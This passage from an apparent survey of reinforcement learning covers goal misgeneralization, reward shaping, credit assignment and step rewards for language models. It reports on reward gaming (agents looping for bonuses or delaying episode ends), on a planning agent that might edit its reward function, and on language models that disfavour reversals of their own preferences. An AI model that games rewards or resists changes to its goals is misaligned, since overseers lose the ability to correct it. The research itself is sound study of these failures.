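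The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The rules and the reward stayed the same. Suppose a training level has 5 keys and 10 chests. Each key lets the agent open one more chest, and chests are easy to find, so collecting every key works well. In a test level with 10 keys and 5 chests, the agent needs only 5 of the keys.

The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes, so it could not rely on memorising a few layouts. On the test levels, it routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which it already held, while chests remained unopened. Its average reward was much lower than on the training levels. The paper does not report how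 often each behaviour occurred.

The two behaviours provide evidence of very different strength under the sacrifice test. The agent's discount factor was 0.999, so it had little reason to hurry. If the last chest gives a reward of 1 and is 10 steps away, going straight there is worth about 0.99. Making a 20-step detour for a useless key first reduces that to about 0.97. The agent gives up only 2% of one chest's reward, and even a slightly imprecise policy might do that. When it chases the keys in the display, it gives up every chest it could still have opened, but this happened only occasionally. The drop in average reward suggests larger losses, if both kinds of level had about the same number of chests the agent could open.

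### Other explanations for the surplus keys

The researchers describe a simple objective that could explain what their agents did, which is to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. They acknowledge that other objectives might also explain it, and they do not conclude that the agents valued keys for themselves.

The agent may still have wanted keys only to open chests but misjudged how many it needed. In training, each extra key had always let it open another chest. An agent that had learned this rule and cared only about chests would also collect surplus keys. The researchers tested the agent without further training, so it had no chance to correct any such mistake.

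The agent may instead have moved towards anything that looked like a key, without wanting anything, since its network received one image at a time and had no memory of earlier ones. This fits its chase after the keys in the display. It already owned those keys, so chasing them makes little sense for an agent that wants to own more.

The paper proposes a formal way to tell goal-directed behaviour from mere reaction. It tests whether the path an agent takes is better explained by an agent pursuing some reward or by a "device" following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. If the first explanation fits better and the agent still earns little reward, the paper classes the failure as goal misgeneralization.

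The researchers tested this method on a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that paths leading to a goal's old location after the goal had moved came from an agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. But they generated these paths from simple rules rather than training anything, and they did not apply the method to keys and chests. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

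Keys and chests is also the only one of the paper's four game experiments that involves a means to the reward. In the other three, the agent learned to go to a place or follow a colour that had merely coincided with the reward.

### Looking for the error in the critic

A PPO agent trains alongside a critic, so an engineer might try to find the fault by checking whether the critic overvalues keys. The researchers examined the critic in a different game, CoinRun, where the agent runs from left to right past obstacles and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

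The researchers compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned the wrong thing. The policy had too, but its error was different. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back, but the actual agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

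This limits the use of the leak L for inspecting such agents, because a PPO agent does not use its critic to choose actions. Someone who read the critic in CoinRun would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall. Even if a critic's values were perfectly correct, the policy could still have learned something else. That leaves the sacrifice test for these agents. CoinRun does not show whether the critic in the key game overvalued keys.

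### Training on more varied levels

More varied training levels can help an agent learn the goal instead of a substitute for it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much better at going to the coin in the tests, and more random placement helped further.

Results were less encouraging in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. At first the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go there. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The results may differ from those with the coins because some of the coins could be anywhere, while the cheese always stayed near the corner, so heading there remained a good start.

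The equivalent for keys and chests would be to include some training levels with surplus keys, but the paper tested varied levels only for the coin and the cheese. With keys, the correction might be slow, because with a discount factor of 0.999 a detour only slightly reduces the agent's discounted return.

The designer also has to predict which substitute the agent might adopt, which is hard. In another of the paper's mazes, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually influenced their agents more strongly than colour in a different set of mazes.

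### What an earlier goal leaves behind

Brown and Young wanted to use the goals an agent has trained on to predict what it will pursue in new situations. In each maze, reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. Twelve agents trained on a single object for 3 million steps. Another 96 then trained on a second object for 3 million more. Another 190 trained with an unrewarded distractor object in the maze.

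To find out what an agent preferred, Brown and Young put it in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They repeated this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, some of which included colours and shapes the agent had never seen. The choices were fairly consistent. When they fitted scores like chess ratings to three quarters of an agent's pairs, the scores predicted which object it reached first more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

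Agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and the new feature less. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued redness more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

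Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its shape. Training on an object adjusts those two weights until the object's value reaches a fixed level T. In the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn and none affects another, each of the two weights changes by

(T − v) / 2

where v is the object's value when training on it begins. If T is 2 and all the weights start at zero, three training histories give these results:

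| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the blue diamond keeps its value of 2, the same as the red cross. The second set of mazes contains no blue diamonds, so the agent never loses reward by wanting one and nothing lowers that value. In the third row, the red cross already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, so training has only half the usual gap to close, and crosses gain only 0.5. The red diamond ends at 2.5 and the red cross at 2, so this agent would prefer the goal it should have given up. These numbers come from the simplified model, not from trained agents.

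The full model lets some features be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature change the value of another. It correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of pairs, again leaving out near ties. A version that ignored the first stage was correct for 77%, and one that ignored the order of the stages was correct for 87%. The agents' preferences therefore depended mainly on which goals they had trained on and less on which came last.

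The model also suggests that leaving the old goal in the maze as an unrewarded distractor during training on the new goal could end the agent's preference for the old one. Each trip to the old goal is a missed reward, so training lowers the weights of that goal's features. But Brown and Young analysed lasting preferences only in agents that had trained without distractors, so they have not shown directly that this works.

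The study has other limits. Each agent trained only once, on at most two goals, and all the agents used the same algorithm and type of network in the same kind of maze. The old goals were also former ends rather than means, since blue diamonds were never a route to red crosses.

The results matter for adopted means when an agent is trained to pursue the means before the goal. Suppose an agent is rewarded for collecting keys early in training and only for opening chests later. The later reward function is correct, but the agent could keep pursuing keys because of the earlier one. This pursuit might even persist more easily than the pursuit of blue diamonds did, because keys would still be useful and the agent would rarely lose anything by collecting them.

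### Two accounts of how a means takes hold

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an agent trained by policy gradients does not necessarily want reward. The reward signal changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. If a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin, the network has been processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives. Training therefore strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and bin it, but does not necessarily make it want the button to be pressed.

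On this account, training for reward equally trains for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, for example, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for reaching the goal. The key collector therefore needs no special explanation, since a key accompanied every reward in the maze.

The original essay claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this claim in November 2022 as not true in general, and later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The claim was too simple even for those methods because they use the advantage to update the policy, so a reward smaller than expected makes the actions before it less likely.

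Critics replied that a reward-seeker, a policy that understands its training and chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded, should outperform a policy that just tries to do the task, so training should favour it over time. This is plausible if pursuing the task or the means reduces reward. But on levels with plenty of chests, a reward-seeker would also have collected every key, so it would have earned no more reward than the key collector. It would do better only if training included levels with surplus keys.

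*Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme with similar ideas, predicts that an agent will acquire many such tendencies. It calls them *shards*, learned patterns that steer behaviour in particular situations. In its main example, a baby gets a lollipop into its mouth, and a crude rule in the brain reinforces whatever became active in the last 30 seconds or so. That could include recognising a red disc, reaching for it, and the crying that made someone bring the lollipop closer. The rule also reinforces random twitches somewhat, but most of these fade because they don't reliably lead to more lollipops. Whatever regularly helps tends to persist, whether it is a means or an end.

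Shard theory predicts an agent with one tendency to seek keys and another to open chests, each active in its own circumstances. The observed behaviour fits this prediction, but it also fits the other explanations. The theory may also overpredict how often agents come to value the means, since many people work for years at jobs they never come to love. The overview itself says that shard theory is "probably not going to pan out", and the theory has no good account of why people get better at assigning credit as they grow older.

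In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes instead considers agents that plan. Such an agent has a learned model of the world and a learned value function that rates plans in terms of the agent's own concepts. Byrnes calls these ratings desires. A separate process compares the ratings with the rewards the agent receives and edits the ratings when the two differ. If the agent rates something at 10 points and it brings a reward of −5, the process might lower the rating of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Because the process has no understanding of the world, it can easily change the rating of the wrong concept.

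Two features of this process could favour a means. First, credit may go mainly to signals that come just before an unexpected reward. Second, editing stops once a concept predicts the reward accurately, so the first adequate concept remains the one the agent values, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers". For example, a child learns to want sweets because eating them predicts reward. Learning later that certain brain signals predict the same reward does not make the person want those signals, because the reward is no longer surprising.

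In the maze, an agent might first learn to want keys. "A key for a chest that is still locked" would be a more accurate concept, but it would get no credit because wanting keys already predicts the same rewards in the training levels. If the agent later found surplus keys, it would expect a reward from each one and not get it. This would start the editing again, and the desire for keys would shrink, much as the stale values in the corridor did.

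An agent that plans can do harm before the reward function can correct it. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, points out that such an agent uses its value function to judge a plan in advance, while the reward function evaluates the plan only after the agent has carried it out. That is too late for some plans, such as one to edit the reward function. People also judge plans in advance when they avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding.

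The same post distinguishes generalisation "upstream" and "downstream" of the reward signal. Both terms describe how a reaction spreads to similar situations, not how wants spread backwards or forwards along a route. For example, a person with an innate aversion to seeing a big spider might believe that one is nearby but out of sight, which is a similar situation. If only the learning downstream of the reward generalises, the belief is unpleasant at first, but the person soon learns that nothing bad follows and that closing their eyes solves the problem. If the brain also generalises upstream, the belief itself triggers a negative reward each time, and the aversion lasts.

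Upstream generalisation could give a means lasting appeal if it closely resembles its end. The brain would then actually reward the means, as in conflated reward, and more experience would not correct the mistake.

The CoinRun result does not show which of the two accounts is right, because they describe different kinds of agent. The CoinRun agent runs past the place its critic values most, which fits Turner's account of tendencies built directly into the policy. But Byrnes's account is about planners that consult a value function before they act, and the CoinRun agent did not do this.

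### Language models that rate means as means

Some evidence suggests that larger language models value means only for what they lead to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models which of two situations they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders, and used the answers to give each situation a numerical score, called its utility. They then wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible outcomes. For example, one starting state might lead to the good outcome 70% of the time and the other 20%.

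If a model values the starting states purely as means, their scores should follow from the scores of the outcomes. If the good outcome scores 10 and the bad one scores 0, the starting states should score 7 and 2. A score of 9 for the first would mean the model values it more than its possible outcomes justify. For each scenario, the researchers fitted a value function with rewards only on the outcomes to the model's scores, then measured the remaining error.

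This error fell substantially as models grew larger. It stayed high when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the larger models' scores did reflect which situations tend to lead to which outcomes, and the good fit was not just the product of a flexible method.

But the corridor's table agent would also get a perfect result on this test until G closed, and using unrealistic probabilities does not replace closing a goal. A high error with those probabilities means that the models' scores did not match them, whereas a withdrawal test would measure whether scores fall when a means stops working.

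The scores also reflect only stated preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had scored highest more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the scores guide answers, but acting over many steps is harder, as Menon and colleagues found with the investment fund.

*Utility Engineering* also asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to disfavour reversals of their strongest preferences more. The researchers say this does not show that present models actively resist such changes. Still, a model could value every means correctly and object to losing its ends, like the planner in the corridor, which turned the lock even though it had no leaked value.

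## Rewarding progress without making it worth repeating

A designer can avoid conflated reward by rewarding only the goal, but the agent then learns nothing about the route until it reaches the goal by chance, which can take a very long time when the goal is far away. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) measured how much rewards along the way can help. They trained agents in a small maze with only one route, where reaching the end gave a reward of 10. After 36 training episodes, 10 of 100 agents could reach the end. When certain squares along the route also gave a reward of 1, all 100 could.

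Each of those squares gave its reward only once per episode. Without that limit, a bonus can keep the agent from the goal. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds 0.25 for every entry into s4, the state next to G. From s4, the agent can step into G for a reward of 1. Stepping back to s3 and returning forever is worth 0.9 × 0.25 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.18, so the agent keeps looping and never enters G, much like the bicycle that rode in circles and the boat that kept hitting the same targets.

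### A bonus that the agent pays back

The plain bonus rewards the agent for arriving at s4 but charges it nothing for leaving. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a way to do both, called potential-based shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, gives the definition and the proof. The designer assigns each state a *potential*, Φ(s), which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

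F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If s4 has a potential of 0.25 and every other state has a potential of zero, stepping from s3 into s4 adds 0.225 to the reward, and leaving s4 in either direction subtracts 0.25. One loop from s4 to s3 and back changes the discounted return by −0.25 + 0.9 × 0.225 = −0.0475, and looping forever changes it by −0.25 in total.

Going straight from s4 to G also adds −0.25. The goal is therefore worth 0.75 from s4 and the endless loop −0.25, a difference of 1, exactly as it was before the designer added anything. To see why, write x₀, x₁, …, x_N for the states the agent passes through. The extra rewards add up to

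[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + … = γᴺ Φ(x_N) − Φ(x₀)

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the last state has a potential of zero, or if the run never ends and γᴺ goes to zero, only −Φ(x₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started.

The same argument works when the environment is random. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and behaving as well as possible from then on. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q gives the Bellman equation for the shaped task, whose solution is

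Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, so the best action is still the best. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original.

The derivation does not require the potential to be accurate. A potential that points away from the goal leaves the best policy unchanged, although the agent may take much longer to find it. Potentials can also be negative, such as minus the distance to the goal. With discounting, a loop may then earn a small gain, but this does no harm because every other action sequence from the same state gains as much in the end.

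Designers can also use potentials to reward subgoals. In one of the 1999 experiments, the agent moved through a grid and had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole trip, or by 4 for a trip estimated at 20 steps.

### When the guarantee fails

Suppose an episode can end in either of two states. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that shaping makes the agent choose the wrong one. With shaping, the first gives 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the first looks better whenever γ is above about 0.10. This happens because shaping subtracts a state's potential only when the agent leaves that state, and the agent never leaves the final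 one.

Grześ first suggested giving no extra reward for the final step, but withdrew the suggestion because the same imbalance could arise in the states just before the end. He instead sets the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops, so the final step cancels the extra reward the agent has accumulated.

This also applies when a time limit ends the episode. Suppose s4 has a potential of 2, the agent starts in s3, and the episode stops after three steps. Going to G is worth 0.9. Stepping into s4, back out and in again is worth 0.9³ × 2, or about 1.46, because the episode ends before the agent leaves s4 again and loses the bonus. If the designer counts the potential of s4 as zero on that last step, the detour is worth nothing. In longer episodes, s4 can keep its usual potential until the time limit.

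For the guarantee to hold, the designer must also use the same discount factor in the extra reward as in the task. If the corridor's formula left it out, an agent in s3 would make a net gain of 0.025 from each trip into s4 and back. When γ is 1, every policy must also eventually reach an end state, according to Klassen's slides.

It is less clear whether the potential may change during training, and two recent papers treat the question differently. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that the guarantee still holds under such changes. *Length Value Model* (2026), which discusses shaping for language models, warns that the standard guarantee no longer directly applies if the potential changes along with the policy.

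Both can be right, because the result depends on which value of the potential is subtracted when the agent leaves a state. Suppose the agent enters s4 when its potential is 0.5, and the potential drops to 0.25 before the agent leaves. If 0.5 is subtracted, the terms still cancel, but if 0.25 is subtracted, the agent gains 0.25 from the visit.

Turning an arbitrary bonus into a potential is harder than it looks. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for this in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it could change the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed gradually reducing the bonus to zero by the end of training.

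### The same as a head start

Shaping the rewards of an agent with a table of values has the same effect as changing the table's initial values. Wiewiora (2011) proves this for Q-learning in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, and says that it extends to other temporal-difference methods.

Suppose two Q-learning agents learn in the corridor, both with a step size of 0.5. Agent A's table starts at zero, and it gets shaping rewards from a potential of 0.25 on s4. Agent B gets no shaping rewards, but its entries for s4 start at 0.25. When agent A first steps from s3 into s4, it gets a reward of 0.225 and raises its entry for that step to 0.1125. Agent B gets no reward for the step, but its target is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, so it makes the same change. On the step into G, A's entry rises from 0 to 0.375 and B's rises from 0.25 to 0.625,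 both increases of 0.375.

Wiewiora proves by induction that if the two agents have the same experiences, they keep making the same updates, and B's entries for a state still exceed A's by that state's potential. The excess is the same for every action in the state, so an agent that chooses by the differences between its entries, as nearly all do, will behave the same way in both cases.

So a potential is a set of stored values that the designer supplies. Shaping fixes conflated reward, because the agent can't increase its total reward by visiting a route state repeatedly. But it doesn't fix stale value. When G closes, a fully trained agent makes six wasted trips with or without shaping.

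Shaping can give stale value even to a new agent. Suppose the designer uses the corridor's old values, from 0.656 to 1, as potentials, then closes G but leaves the shaping in place. A new agent starts with values of zero for all the route states. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, it also makes six trips to the goal, which has never given it a reward. It eventually stops, because shaping doesn't change which policy is best. But a designer who withdraws a goal needs to check the potentials as well as the reward.

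Shaping also cannot prevent an agent from coming to value a means for its own sake. Its guarantee covers only which policies are best under the reward, and in the mazes with keys and chests the reward was already correct.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that Wiewiora's equivalence holds only under unrealistically strict conditions, since it compares agents with the same sequence of experiences. This condition is less restrictive than it sounds for agents that store their value estimates in tables, because they choose each action with the same probability and so get the same experiences on average. The objection is stronger for neural networks, where a designer can't easily set the starting values and one update changes the estimates for many states. Wiewiora left continuous state spaces to future work.

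The equivalence also explains why shaping sometimes helps very little. The ideal potential is each state's true value under the best policy, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that even with this potential, learning speed depends on the table's initial values. Adding a constant to the potential can help as much as choosing better initial values.

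### Waypoints that can be passed only once

Potentials require an estimate of progress for every state. Zhai and colleagues study a simpler approach, in which the agent can collect each bonus only once per episode. Some tasks already work this way. Pac-Man, for example, can't eat the same pellet twice. In other tasks, the designer has to add to the state description whether the agent has collected each bonus.

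If every route to the goal passes the same waypoints in the same order, such bonuses speed up learning and the agent still takes the shortest path. On a four-by-four example grid, value iteration needs eight sweeps to find the way when only the goal is rewarded. With bonuses it needs three sweeps, which equals the longest distance between one reward and the next.

When there are several routes, the agent may prefer the one with more bonuses. Zhai and colleagues built a maze with three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors, and gave 2 points for every key picked up and every door opened. The shortest route took 12 steps. With a reward of 10 for the goal, all 100 agents eventually settled on a 24-step route with more doors. With a reward of 1,000, agents averaged about 12.2 steps after the same amount of training.

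In the corridor, a one-time bonus of 0.25 in a side room next to s4 is enough to make the agent take a detour. Visiting the room, coming back and then entering G is worth 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06, while going straight to G is worth 1. If the room has a potential of 0.25 instead, the detour is worth only 0.81, so the agent goes straight to G.

A one-time bonus therefore limits conflated reward without removing it. If the hospital robot got a bonus for its first visit to the pharmacy each day, it would still go there once on days when nobody had ordered anything.

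Rewards for states the agent can return to are riskier. In the Pac-Man experiment, an agent that got 1 point for each pellet won 98.4% of its games after 2,500 training episodes. Adding a point for each step survived reduced this to 12.9%, because the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost. An agent with neither reward won 96%, so by then the pellet bonus made little difference. The bonus had helped much more at 1,000 episodes, when it raised the win rate from 0.6% to 78%.

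Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping repeatable rewards small relative to the reward for the goal. They note that OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota 2* fits this pattern. The program received a reward of 5 for a win and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, which can happen only once per tower, but just 0.006 for gaining gold.

### Moving the reward to the decisive step

Another approach gives the agent the existing reward earlier, without adding more. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a neural network on completed episodes to predict the final return from what has happened so far. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in that prediction.

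Suppose an agent passes a key early in each episode and reaches a locked door much later. Opening the door gives a reward of 1, and the agent picked up the key in half of past episodes. At the start, the network predicts a total reward of 0.5. The prediction rises to 1 if the agent takes the key and falls to 0 if it walks past. The agent is rewarded by the change in the prediction, so it gets 0.5 at the start, then 0.5 or −0.5 at the key, and nothing at the door. The rewards in each episode still total 1 or 0.

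Moving the reward between steps doesn't change the best policies as long as the total stays the same, even if the network moves it to the wrong steps. In the ideal case, the expected future reward after every step is zero, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that, on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, their method learned exponentially faster than reward shaping, which leaves the original late reward in place.

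The ideal reward at each step is the difference between two successive action values, which are specific to one policy in one environment. If somebody changes the lock so that the key no longer works, the network still raises its prediction when the agent picks up the key. A system that bases rewards on predicted returns will keep giving the agent 0.5 for a useless key until the network has learned from enough new episodes, so the outdated estimate becomes a conflated reward. The system can instead base rewards on actual returns, with a correction of −1 at the end of the episode, but then the agent has to learn from a late signal again.

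### The advantage as a reward

If a designer uses the true values as potentials, the shaped reward for each action equals its advantage under the best policy. In the corridor, every step forward earns 0 and a step back from s2 earns about −0.15. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that developers who learn rewards from people's choices often learn this advantage function by accident.

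If people compare clips by *regret*, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available, developers who fit the standard formula to those choices learn the optimal advantage and use it as a reward. This does no harm when the learned advantage is exact. The best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn less, so an agent that maximises its total reward picks the best action every time.

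This need not contradict the result of Marklund and colleagues, in which the learned reward was the value function and the agent stopped one step short. Both theories predict the same choice when two one-step clips start in the same state. The value of the next state and the advantage of the action then differ only by an amount that depends on the starting state. Such comparisons can't determine that amount, and the wrong amount can let the agent gain reward by going around a loop.

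An error of this kind can be as simple as adding 0.2 to every advantage in the corridor, which changes no comparison between clips of equal length. Stepping from s4 to s3 then earns 0.01 and stepping back earns 0.2, so looping forever has a discounted return of (0.01 + 0.18) / 0.19 = 1. Entering G earns only 0.2 and ends the episode, so the agent stays in the loop.

Knox and colleagues tested learned, imperfect advantages in 90 small grid worlds, with simulated people who chose by regret. In each of 1,080 runs, they compared an agent that maximised the learned function as a reward with one that simply took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, which agent did better depended, as predicted, on whether the most profitable loop gained or lost reward. The agent that treated the function as a reward avoided ending the episode if the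 loop gained reward, and hurried to end the episode if the loop lost reward, even in tasks where it should have carried on.

Developers can reduce the problem by letting clips continue past the end of the episode, where nothing more happens. This gives the learned function a fixed zero point, and it moved the best advantage in each state closer to zero, though not exactly to zero. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is usually not ruinous, but they warn against relying on it because it often gives the agent an arbitrary bias for or against finishing.

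An exact advantage can also fail if the environment changes. Suppose somebody swaps the corridor's controls, so that "forward" now moves the agent away from G. The old advantages still give 0 for "forward" and a penalty for "back", so the agent walks to s0 and stays there. A shaping reward computed from the states the agent reaches would not have this fault. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly notes that when learned rewards are shaped, they can speed up training but may stop producing the best behaviour when the environment works differently.

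### Step-by-step rewards for language models

Language models have the same problem of late rewards. Scoring partial responses would give earlier feedback, but *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) explains that the reward model may be inaccurate on them because it never saw any in training. The paper proposes dividing the finished response's score among its parts using Shapley values, which come from game theory and credit each part with its average contribution. The shares add up to the original score, so repeating a useful phrase earns nothing unless it improves the whole response.

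Other recent methods reward each step by the change in some measure of progress. *TACO* (2026) trains models that use tools such as a calculator or search engine. It checks whether the model could answer correctly before and after using the tool, and rewards the difference. The paper presents this as potential-based shaping with a discount factor of 1, but calls it a soundness argument rather than a guarantee, partly because training with GRPO applies the reward to whole responses instead of each step.

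Shaping has no effect in GRPO if the potentials cover the whole response and end at zero, as Grześ requires, and GRPO uses only the total reward. All responses to a prompt start from the same state, so shaping adds the same amount to each response's reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average. Such shaping can help only if training gives each step its own credit.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) has this problem. It scores the quality of a model's reasoning, uses the score as a potential and claims that the best policy stays the same. But its step rewards add up to the score of the finished response, which should be zero. If two responses are both correct and their reasoning scores 0.2 and 0.8, training will favour the second. The developers may well want that, but they have then added a new goal as well as a signal of progress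 towards the old one.

Rewards that language models write for other agents are also not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges this about its own generated rewards, which omit the discount correction and may penalize standing still. It warns that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which path the agent prefers, and that repeated bonuses can encourage the agent to delay finishing.

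Knox and colleagues point out that chatbot training usually treats each reply as a complete task and ignores later turns, so a model can't gain by postponing the end of a conversation. This is why most chatbots have so far avoided endless loops. Training on whole conversations or long tasks with tools removes that protection. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would involve training the same model on such tasks twice, once with step rewards that end at zero and once with step rewards that don't, and measuring how often it puts off finishing.

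## Storing value together with the goal it serves

The table agent in the corridor keeps walking to G after G closes because its entry of 0.9 for s3 is not linked to G. Potential-based shaping does not fix this. Several designs keep that link, so changing the goal changes the value of the whole route at once. Another approach is to be stricter about which actions get credit.

### Asking whether the reward would have come anyway

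Discounting gives an action more credit the closer it comes to a reward, whether or not it helped. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, replace closeness with a counterfactual question: would the agent still have got this reward if it had acted differently? Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), computes a contribution coefficient for each action a in state s and each later reward u. For a reward that comes at most once, it is

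w(s, a, u) = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1

P(u | s, a) is the chance of getting the reward after taking the action, and P(u | s) is the chance if the agent chooses as it usually does. Training multiplies each later reward by this coefficient instead of by a discount.

In the main test of COCOA, an agent moves along a track. It can pick up a key on the first step, then collects apples with varying rewards, and finally reaches a door. Only the key opens the door, which has treasure behind it. Suppose the agent takes the key half the time. Taking it raises the chance of treasure from 0.5 to 1, so that action has a coefficient of 1, and leaving it has a coefficient of −1. Taking the key doesn't affect the apples, so its coefficient for them is 0, and the apple rewards no longer obscure the key's effect. With 100 steps between key and door, COCOA needed less experience to learn the task than the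 standard methods did. An older method, which measured whether an action helped the agent reach a later state, did much worse. Every later state includes whether the agent holds the key, so that method credited taking the key for every apple.

The key rightly keeps its full credit for the treasure, because the agent can't open the door without it. If the door opened with or without the key, the coefficient would be 0. COCOA therefore removes unearned credit. Stale value is a different problem, because s3's value of 0.9 was fully earned while G was open.

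When the designer removes the treasure, the coefficient times the reward becomes zero, so training stops strengthening the habit of taking the key but doesn't weaken it. If taking the key carries a penalty of 0.05, continued training will gradually weaken the habit.

COCOA also learns from a very noisy signal when the rewards right after each action are random, because it applies the coefficients only to later rewards and handles immediate ones in the old way. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a 50-step task in which only the first action matters. The last step gives a reward of 0.02 or −0.02 depending on that action, while every earlier step gives −0.08 or 0.12 at random. The paper's method, R-HCA, extends the counterfactual weighting to immediate rewards. It learned much faster than COCOA even when both had perfect information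 about which actions contributed to which rewards.

R-HCA is better only in some settings. In another test, the agent moved a paddle to catch a falling fruit, but the paddle froze after a set number of moves. When it froze after four moves and the other rewards were very noisy, R-HCA did well and a standard method with a critic failed almost entirely. With less noise, the standard method was best in nearly every case. It also did far better in a moon-landing game, where useful feedback comes soon after each action. Both counterfactual methods rely on a model of the agent's past choices, and that model needs retraining whenever the policy changes.

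### One value for each state and goal

A *goal-conditioned value function* takes a state and a goal as inputs and gives the value of that state for that goal. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work by Schmidhuber and Huber from 1990 and 1991, in which extra inputs identified the task. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, defines the reward as 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else, so each goal has its own Bellman equation. A small network can represent the function. The one in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) takes the coordinates of the agent and the goal, four numbers in total, and passes them through two layers of 128 units to produce one value.

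In the corridor, the goal could be either G or the door beside s0. If reaching the current goal gives a reward of 1, the values are:

| Current goal | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |
| Door | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.656 |

When the designer switches the goal from G to the door, an agent in s3 starts using the bottom row and turns round at once. The top row stays in the table in case G becomes the goal again, but until then the agent gives up nothing to reach G.

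A goal that ends without a replacement is harder to handle. The agent needs a row of zeros for "no goal", and its training has to include that case, because training on the other two rows doesn't determine what a network will output for an input it wasn't trained on.

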